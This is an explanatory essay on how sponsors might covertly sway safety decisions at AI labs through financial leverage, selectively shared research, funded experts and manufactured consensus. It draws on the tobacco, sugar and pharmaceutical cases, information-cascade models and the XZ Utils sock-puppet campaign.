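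None of these moves is evidence of a plan to weaken any lab. Leike had already resigned from OpenAI when Anthropic announced it was hiring him, and he publicly criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety. A lab that loses people this way may be responsible for the loss. Researchers who change employers usually continue doing safety work, so a move could benefit the industry as a whole even when it hurts one company.

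An operation would need something more than an ordinary job offer, such as a recruiter who hid the real client or an offer of a job that nobody meant the person to do. It might look like an unusually generous fellowship at a new institute, but many honest fellowships also fit that description.

### Investors and suppliers

Organisational leverage is power over a whole organisation gained through investment, contracts, grants or legal pressure. A sponsor with this leverage can ensure that the organisation would lose too much by following the advice of the people who assess a model, so the sponsor does not need to persuade them. Grants matter mostly through the research they fund, which raises separate problems.

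Anthropic's structure limits what shareholders can do with votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board's directors. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them.

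In November Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion voting shares at $83 each. A private sale of Class N shares at the same price raised about $26 billion more, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). A buyer of every share in the public offering still could not outvote the founders or choose most of the board. The purchase would also be hard to keep secret, because American law requires investors to disclose a stake of more than 5% in a listed company's voting shares.

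The same arrangement gives a few insiders a great deal of power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, a sponsor shut out by the voting rules would have more reason to approach a founder in person.

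Investors can also apply pressure without votes. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot, analysts might decide that Anthropic was too slow and too safe, and angry investors could make its quarterly calls unpleasant. Many employees own shares, so a delay that lowered the share price would also cost them money. Such pressure can distort a safety decision in full view of everyone at the company, even when no sponsor is involved.

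Suppliers may have more leverage, because a lab cannot train or run its models without computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion he says it had on hand before the share sale. Under one contract, the company pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX also develops its own AI models, so in principle a competitor could give Anthropic three months to replace two clusters of data centres.

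SpaceX has an obvious reason not to do that, because the contract is worth $15 billion a year. The contract is also publicly known. An influence operation would begin if a supplier privately told one executive that it might cancel unless a model came out on schedule, and the executive presented this to the review team as an ordinary business deadline. The team would then weigh the risks of a release without knowing why the date had become fixed. No such conversation is known to the public, but people tend to avoid writing such conversations down.

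Some partners have several kinds of leverage at once. In 2024, Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic, which committed to using Amazon's Trainium chips. Such an investor has reasons to protect the lab from failure, but if it objected to a pause, it would be hard to tell which of its interests it was defending.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The clearest case of organisational leverage against a frontier lab is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the designation came after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump also said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

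The government argues that elected leaders and military commanders, not a private supplier, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Officials said they did not want to spy on Americans en masse and that the law already restricted it. They also argued that a company able to influence how its models behave could let the military down when it depended on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The company also argued that the government was punishing it for what it had said.

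Any customer can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and the military has a reasonable claim to choose its own tools. The designation went beyond a lost sale and became leverage over the organisation because it also threatened Anthropic's business with companies that work for the military.

Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the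 ruling still stood as of mid-November.

The dispute gives some idea of how well open pressure works, though it was too public to count as an influence operation. Anthropic went to court and kept its two limits, but it has warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends and said customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reported. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said ruled out the same two uses. Other labs can see the consequences of refusing, and a covert sponsor could exploit that by quietly encouraging officials to punish a rival.

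Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its advocacy could expose employees to visa measures, though it identified no case in which the government had completed one. A researcher who might lose the right to live in the country has a strong reason to keep quiet in a meeting, even if nobody has made a threat.

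### What a free lunch does to a doctor's judgement

Most offers to lab staff, such as a dinner, a flight to a conference or a small consulting fee, are worth far less than a government contract. Nobody seems to have measured how these offers affect safety decisions, but medicine has good data on a similar question because American drug companies must report their payments to doctors.

*Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) matched those reports with the prescriptions of 279,669 doctors, focusing on four brand-name drugs that competed with similar medicines. About 95% of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to choose it over the alternatives than doctors who had accepted none. The odds were 18% higher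 for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and more than twice as high for desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant. Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at higher rates still.

The comparison covers a single year, so it cannot show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives prefer to visit doctors who already like their product, and those doctors may be more willing to attend a lunch. Doctors may also have learned something useful about the drug during the meal.

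Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) addressed part of this problem in *Drug firms' payments and physicians' prescribing behavior in Medicare Part D* by following the same doctors over time. Doctors who were about to receive a payment showed the same prescribing trend as other doctors. In the months just after the payment, they prescribed more of the paying company's drug. The drugs they chose were slightly less effective on average, but the difference was too small to matter much to patients. When a drug lost its patent, paid doctors switched to cheap generics as quickly as other doctors.

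Most of the wider literature finds a link in the same direction. *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 89 of those analyses, payments were associated with more prescribing of the company's drugs, more expensive prescribing or more use of branded drugs. Nearly all of this research is observational, so something else that changed at the time of a payment could still explain part of the link.

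A doctor choosing between two similar pills makes a small decision alone, hundreds of times a year. Release decisions at a lab are rare, and many people argue over each one, so one person's slight preference may get lost. It could still matter a lot if the evidence is evenly balanced and that person is writing the summary.

The doctors also knew who was paying for lunch, so if the meals did change what they prescribed, knowing the sponsor was not enough to protect them. Disclosing a gift lets colleagues discount the recipient's advice, but it probably does not restore the recipient's judgement.

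### Career programmes and investors with a cause

People have accused the effective altruism movement in particular of placing its members in AI labs. The movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its supporters regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on reducing that danger and lists some safety and security jobs at frontier labs. The charity's largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gives away the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

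Critics see an organised effort to shape how people at AI labs think. The same few funders have paid for courses, fellowships, research groups and career advice, so a safety researcher may have met most of their colleagues and outside reviewers through one network. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards distant risks and away from present harms.

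Some of the criticism comes from people who share the movement's fears. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should stop listing any jobs at OpenAI, because the company had behaved recklessly and good recruits would only help it. 80,000 Hours kept some of OpenAI's safety and security roles on its job board. The disagreement is evidence against the idea that the movement has one plan for the labs.

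Defenders reply that this is ordinary advocacy. Churches, trade unions and environmental groups also encourage their members to take jobs where they can do good. The funders publish their grants, 80,000 Hours publishes the reasons for its advice, and the people who follow that advice apply under their own names.

The defenders have the better argument on the three tests for an influence operation. The sponsor and the purpose are public, and there is no evidence that these programmes depend on deceiving or threatening anybody. For example, Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to OpenAI when it granted the lab $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. He shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to Daniela Amodei, the sister of one of them and now Anthropic's president. The foundation disclosed all this when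 it announced the grant, so a reader who reasonably thought the arrangement unwise had enough information to explain why.

The critics still have a point about concentration. Members of a safety team who have all read the same authors and attended the same courses may all make the same mistake, and disclosure does not prevent that. This is a good reason for a lab to recruit more widely, but it is not evidence of covert influence.

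The same tests apply to investors who want faster AI development. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023 that counted "existential risk" among the ideas his side was fighting. In 2025 his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in pledges that opposes strict AI rules. The backers and the aim are public here too. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has a known link to the fund but does not have to name its donors, so it is harder to judge who is behind each of its campaigns.

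Suspicion is more justified when someone inside a lab has an interest that colleagues do not know about. An adviser might argue for an early release while holding an undisclosed stake in a company that needs the model, or a reviewer might call for a delay while negotiating a grant from a group that campaigns for one. Colleagues could fairly ask either about the money. Asking which movement they belong to would be much less useful, because an engineer who once took advice from 80,000 Hours, or who read Andreessen's manifesto and agreed with it, has no real sponsor.

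## Shaping the research and arguments that staff rely on

Lab employees learn much of what they know about AI risk from papers, tests that outside groups designed, conferences and consultants who interpret results. A sponsor who can shape these sources does not need to recruit, hire or frighten anyone at the lab, because staff who rely on them will give wrong advice in good faith.

A sponsor can shape the research that staff rely on without publishing anything false. When a question is hard, competent studies of it disagree, partly by chance. The sponsor can spread the results it likes, or support the researchers who tend to produce them. The best evidence that this works comes from tobacco, food and medicine, so applying it to frontier labs is an analogy.

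### How tobacco companies used real research

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article on smoking called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year researchers in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and in December 1953 they decided to "fight science with science", as Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) put it in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

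On January 4, 1954, the tobacco industry ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954). The companies told readers that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They promised to pay for research into tobacco and health under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry.

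Some of this was defensible at the time. A few eminent scientists doubted the link, and an experiment on mice could not settle what happens in people. The companies and trade associations behind the advertisement also signed it, though they hid its purpose. Hill & Knowlton ran the new research committee for the industry from one floor below its offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

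The committee hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. In 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favouring the industry and cast doubt on the rest. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing, which means publicising only the genuine results that favour one conclusion.

The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, also gave grants. By 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) accepts that much of this research was sound. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred basic cancer biology, or research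 into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

One scientist the tobacco industry supported, Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work probably helped save lives. It was also useful to the tobacco companies, because every other proven cause of lung cancer made it easier to argue that cigarettes might not be responsible.

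The companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease. Lawsuits made their documents public in the 1990s, some 40 years after the advertisement. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 1998 settlement dissolved the council. In 2006, a federal judge found "overwhelming evidence" that the industry had broken racketeering laws, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

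It is harder to say how much the campaign delayed action against smoking. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the industry gave a lot of money to politicians, so change might have been slow even without the campaign.

### The sugar industry and the Harvard review

The sugar industry spent much less and hid the payment. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reconstructs what happened from the internal documents of a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation. In 1965, after press coverage of a possible link between sugar and heart disease, the foundation commissioned Harvard nutrition researchers to review the research. It paid them about $48,000 in 2016 dollars, according to *Sugar industry funding of research, 1967 style (with many lessons for today)* (Nestle, 2016). Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard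 Research* reports that the foundation also examined drafts and made clear that it wanted to protect sugar's reputation.

The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 and did not mention the foundation's money. According to UCSF (2016), the university where Kearns and her co-authors worked, the review concluded there was "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent coronary heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat.

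In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, the historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) dispute that the money explains this conclusion, drawing on archives and the science of the period. The Harvard group had long believed that saturated fat was the main dietary danger. It had just finished a major study that supported this view, even though the study was partly funded by the dairy industry and the finding was against that industry's interests. The American Heart Association was already telling Americans to limit saturated fat, while the theory about sugar had few supporters.

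The two sides debated this in letters to *Science*. Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that the reviewers had applied a double standard by judging the evidence against sugar more harshly, and that the reviewers' earlier beliefs did not excuse this. They also denied having concluded that the review changed the course of dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the payment, and quoted interviews in which members of the other team had said the review delayed a consensus on sugar for decades.

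The historians have the stronger argument about cause, but it does not excuse the foundation. If they are right, the foundation found respected experts who already agreed with it, paid them to write up their opinion for other doctors, and let readers assume that nobody had paid for the work. A lab that checked those experts for corruption would have found honest people with a consistent record.

In the 1970s the foundation also stopped funding a project and did not disclose preliminary data that strengthened the case that sugar raises triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood associated with heart disease.

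### Six misses out of twenty

A small calculation shows how far selective sharing can mislead a careful reader. Suppose that 20 honest studies test for a hazard that exists, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If there were no hazard, each study would have a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. As expected, 14 of the 20 studies detect the hazard and six miss it.

A sponsor now sends the six misses to a reader who gives the hazard a 50% chance and assumes they are the whole record. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds for each result by the probability of that result if the hazard exists, divided by its probability if the hazard doesn't exist. For a miss, that ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.316. Six misses multiply the odds by 0.316⁶, or about 0.00099, so the reader ends up giving the hazard about a 0.1% chance.

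Each detection multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.05, which is 14. All the studies together therefore give odds of 14¹⁴ × 0.316⁶, or about 11 trillion to one in favour of the hazard.

| What the reader sees | Odds that the hazard exists | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The six misses | 1 to 1,008 | 0.1% |
| Six misses and one detection | 1 to 72 | 1.4% |
| Six misses and two detections | 1 to 5 | 16% |
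| Six misses and three detections | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| All 20 studies | 11 trillion to 1 | Nearly certain |

The reader's mistake was to treat a selection of studies as the full record, though every study was real and the arithmetic was correct. If the reader had known that there were 20 studies and that the sponsor would send six misses whenever it could find six, their confidence that the hazard was real would have fallen only from 50% to about 37%. The chance of at least six misses among the 20 is 58% if the hazard is real and nearly 100% if it is not.

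These numbers assume that false alarms are rare, which is why a few detections outweigh many misses. A field with more false alarms would need more detections. The calculation also assumes that the studies are independent. If twenty studies share a bad method, they provide much less evidence than the calculation suggests.

### A model of selective sharing

Weatherall and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether the same trick works when the honest scientists can speak to the audience too. It runs in rounds:

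1. Scientists choose between two actions. Everybody knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better or a little worse than A.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who favour B try it a fixed number of times in each round, and those who favour A stay with A and learn nothing new about B.
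3. The scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
4. Policymakers run no experiments. They start out doubting B and learn from some of the scientists.
5. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B happened to do badly.

Weatherall and colleagues simulated a propagandist who misleads policymakers without inventing results or contacting the scientists. They ran each version of the model 1,000 times and looked at the runs in which the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth. In one version, 20 scientists each tried the better action ten times a round. The policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist. When there was one, the policymakers came to prefer the worse action, although hearing from more scientists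 reduced the damage.

Small studies give a propagandist the most material. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten trials will make it look worse than A. The share falls to about 13% with 100 trials and to less than 0.1% with 1,000. Adding scientists does not always help. A policymaker who has time to listen to only five of them will hear no more from the honest side when the field doubles, while the propagandist will have twice as many results to choose from.

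The policymaker's belief moves roughly according to a simple formula:

new belief = old belief × Y_S × Y_P

The scientists' average effect, Y_S, is always above one, and the propagandist's average effect, Y_P, is always below one. If their product is less than one, belief in the truth falls each round, so a longer scientific debate lowers it further.

In a second version, the propagandist pays for its own studies and publishes only the convenient ones. This works best when each study is tiny. With money for 1,000 trials, the propagandist could run a single study, which would almost certainly favour B, or it could run 1,000 one-trial studies and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed. This strategy also worked, but sharing other people's results was often cheaper and more effective, and left the sponsor less exposed.

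The policymakers in the model are more trusting than most people. They never question why the propagandist keeps sending them bad news about B, and they count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist without changing the general pattern. The simulation is good evidence that selective sharing can mislead people who reason honestly, but much weaker evidence about how often it misleads readers who have learned to be suspicious.

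### Paying researchers who already agree

A sponsor can also change which results exist. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suggested that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats might prevent deaths from heart attacks. He warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and worked with a group that judged them by how many patients died. Such trials took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks.

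Drug companies funded the quicker method. They also convened a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. When Winkle later noticed signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and became influential without changing the opinions he held before the companies funded him.

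In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Estimates put the number of deaths they caused at tens of thousands or more. Several researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial, which is a good reason to think those researchers were honest.

Holman and Bruner based a simulation of 20 researchers on this history. The simulated patients do better without the drug (a 50% success rate) than with it (45%). Each researcher uses a slightly different method, so one might measure the drug's success rate as 42% and another as 49%. Researchers who run more trials have more effect on their colleagues' beliefs. They are also more likely to train the newcomers who occasionally replace departing researchers, and newcomers adopt their teacher's method.

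A company then gives extra funding to anyone whose method overstates the drug's success by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points. Each researcher starts with between 50 and 100 trials a round, and the funding pays for perhaps 20 more. By design, the funding does not change the recipient's beliefs or methods. Yet even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. The effect disappeared only when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had nobody to select.

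Holman and Bruner added an independent funder that rewarded the most productive researchers. This made the bias worse, because the researchers the company favoured were now the most productive. The independent funder reduced the bias only when it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

This model assumes that the company knows each researcher's bias in advance, which no real funder does. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) presents a version in which the company has to learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists produce results it likes. The company could still push the community away from the truth, most easily when methods varied a lot. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random slowed the effect considerably.

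This kind of selection becomes an influence operation when the sponsor conceals its identity or poses as a neutral supporter of good science, as some states did through front organisations during the Cold War. A company that openly gives grants to people whose methods it prefers may not be running one, because it hides neither its identity nor its purpose.

### Who pays for AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar patterns in AI. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for signs of funding from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics since 2015, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When graduate funding and past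 jobs were also counted, 32 of the 33 had received money from at least one of the companies.

They also found that all but one of the ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. A conference on the social effects of technology, now called FAccT, had taken money from such companies every year. Of the 17 commentaries they identified in *Nature* and *Science* on AI's effects on society, ten had an author with a financial link to one of them.

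These figures cover the years before ChatGPT and come from four elite universities. Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the funding of 118 other professors. They do not claim that the companies intended to influence anyone or that the money changed any particular finding. Among all the professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had company money, which is also 58%, so the companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general without singling out those who wrote about ethics.

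The field has become more dependent on companies since then. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry had built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Companies contributed to 38% of the papers at leading AI conferences in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Frontier labs now pay for outside safety research too. OpenAI and partners announced $10 million in grants in December 2023, and in July 2024 Anthropic offered to fund outside groups to develop tests for dangerous capabilities.

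Much of this work is good, and some of it would not exist without industry support, because academics often cannot study a frontier model unless its owner gives them access. Evidence from medicine partly supports the defence of industry money. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews of many drug trials, which found that company-sponsored trials were at least as well conducted as independent ones but significantly more likely to favour the sponsor.

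Both findings can be true if companies choose which questions to ask, which comparisons to make and which results to publish. A lab that checks only the quality of each paper would therefore miss this selection, but rejecting every company-funded paper would discard much of what is known about AI.

### What this could look like at a lab

Safety evaluations have a weakness similar to the one in the heart drug research. To find out whether a model would help somebody do serious harm, a lab can give it a set of questions and have a score the same day, or spend months on a controlled study of what people manage to do with the model's help. The quick score is a stand-in for the danger, and nobody can be sure how good it is. Suppose one research group's method tends to produce reassuring scores and another's alarming ones. A sponsor who wanted an early release could fund the first group, and a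 rival who wanted a delay could fund the second. Within a few years, the favoured method might look like the standard one.

That might take too long to be worthwhile, since labs often revise their tests. But the field is small and young, so a few million dollars would have a much larger effect on it than on cardiology.

FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) made up of very difficult mathematics problems, is a real example of funding that was not disclosed at first. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not publicly acknowledge the funding until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had answered about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch said that its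 contract had prevented it from disclosing this sooner and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this promise or distorted the test, and the test had nothing to do with safety. Still, for several weeks, researchers used the benchmark without knowing that a company with an interest in the scores had paid for it.

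Commissioned papers could work as the sugar review did. For example, a review of the evidence on whether safeguards against misuse hold up would save a risk team weeks of reading. If the author gave too much weight to the small tests in which the safeguards held, the team would notice only by checking the original studies. Disclosing who paid for the review would at least give the team a reason to check.

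A conference sponsor can choose the speakers and the question they discuss. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a conference that Google planned and sponsored to influence policymakers on antitrust, with one "token Google critic" on the programme. An AI safety workshop on how to make release decisions faster could be honest, yet its participants might never discuss whether to release at all.

Consultants are useful to a sponsor because listeners take them for neutral experts. The tobacco company Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous connection to the industry who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. The equivalent for an AI lab would be an outside specialist it asks to interpret a worrying test result. That specialist might sincerely have held the same opinion for ten years and still have a sponsor who chose them because of it.

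Lab staff have a big advantage over the policymakers in the simulation because they can test their own model and look at the raw results. Selective sharing would probably work better on questions they can't test themselves, such as how often criminals have misused similar models or whether a safeguard worked at another company. On those questions, they may have little evidence beyond what somebody has chosen to send them.

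## Creating a false impression of what colleagues and the public think

Lab employees can't easily check what their colleagues think. Someone deciding whether to object to a release may know the views of ten people they work with, but has to guess everyone else's from meetings, chat channels, open letters and social media. A sponsor who distorts that guess, so that people who would have objected believe they are alone, may not need to convince them that the model is safe.

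### Why people go along with a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed small groups of students a line and asked which of three other lines was the same length. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and in most rounds they gave the same wrong answer aloud. In those rounds, the real participants went along with the group about a third of the time, although people who did the task alone almost never made a mistake. Around a quarter of the real participants never went along.

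Errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level when one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer. They also fell sharply when participants wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud. Some participants told Asch they had come to doubt their own eyes. Others had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out.

Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder than comparing lines, so lab staff have a much better reason than Asch's students to take other people's opinions seriously. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that even rational people can fall into an information cascade, in which they ignore their own evidence because of what others chose before them, and the group stops learning.

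Suppose reviewers take turns saying whether a worrying test result is real or noise. Both possibilities are equally likely at first, and each reviewer has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. They hear each other's conclusions but not the reasons, and anyone who is torn goes with their own impression.

If the first two reviewers both call the result noise, the third should agree even if their own impression is that it is real, because two impressions outweigh one. Later reviewers learn nothing from the third's agreement, so they face the same choice. If the result is real and each reviewer's own impression is right 70% of the time, the first two are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Otherwise they disagree, their impressions cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. In a large group, the chance of ending up in a wrong cascade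 is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If 21 reviewers voted without hearing each other, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

Now suppose a sponsor controls only the first speaker, who calls the result noise. The next reviewer has a 30% chance of wrongly agreeing, which starts the cascade at once. In the other 70% of cases, the reviewer disagrees and the group starts afresh with the usual 16% risk. The overall risk of a wrong cascade therefore rises to about 41%. If the sponsor controlled the first two speakers, it would succeed every time.

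Real meetings are less fragile than this because people explain their reasoning and return to questions. But Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in the laboratory in 1997, using students, coloured balls and small cash rewards. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where one was possible.

People can also misjudge what their group thinks when nobody in it has changed their mind. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported in 2020 that most young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, and that most underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. About a third of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with about a quarter of the others.

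That experiment corrected a false impression, and creating one might be harder. The wider evidence on silence is also fairly weak. Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between thinking that others share an opinion and being willing to express it. The link was strongest when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. Working on a small safety team is closer to that than to arguing with strangers online.

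### The pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils

The best-documented case of apparently false supporters helping someone gain control of important software began in 2021. It involved XZ Utils, a free file-compression tool that comes with most Linux systems, including many internet servers. Lasse Collin, a volunteer who had designed its file format with help from others in the 2000s, was maintaining the software largely alone.

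The programmer Russ Cox pieced together what happened from public emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and later sent more. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Tan's work, though Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for the delays and said that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

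The emails got harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry, "but the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else. On June 29 Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of the year Tan could change the project's code directly, and in 2023 Tan took over its releases.

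In February 2024 Tan published a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get into computers running that version. Unfamiliar accounts then appeared again, this time urging the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the new release.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logging in to a test machine was using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that he first suspected Debian's copy of the software, then realised that the problem came from the project itself. According to *Half a Second*, Mastronardi's (2026) book about the case, the delay that caught his attention was about half a second. Freund warned Debian and other distributors privately on March 28, 2024, and the public the next day. The backdoored versions had reached only test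 editions of Linux, and nobody is known to have used them to break in. Nobody has identified the person or group behind Jia Tan.

The evidence that Kumar and Ens were invented is strong but circumstantial. Many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and were never used on the project's mailing list again. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, studied the project's code and messages and found no direct link between the accounts. They counted eight newcomers to the mailing list during the months when Tan was gaining trust, six of whom were active only in that period. Only two of the newcomers pressed Collin to do more, but because he was working alone, they could apparently pass for the community.

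Cox thinks the pressure worked. It came before the handover, but Collin was also overworked and Tan was doing useful work, so Tan might eventually have gained control without it. Przymus and Durieux found that only eight of Tan's code changes were malicious, and that much of the rest was documentation and translation. Collin had also mentioned a bigger role for Tan before the harshest emails arrived.

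A similar approach failed soon afterwards. The OpenJS Foundation, which looks after JavaScript software used by billions of websites, received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders asked for an urgent update to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" and to be made maintainers of a project they had barely worked on. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, reported that none of the senders got access. The foundation had security policies and a council to receive the emails, whereas Collin had to answer his own. The alert lists warning signs such as endorsements from other unknown people, false urgency, and messages that make a maintainer feel inadequate.

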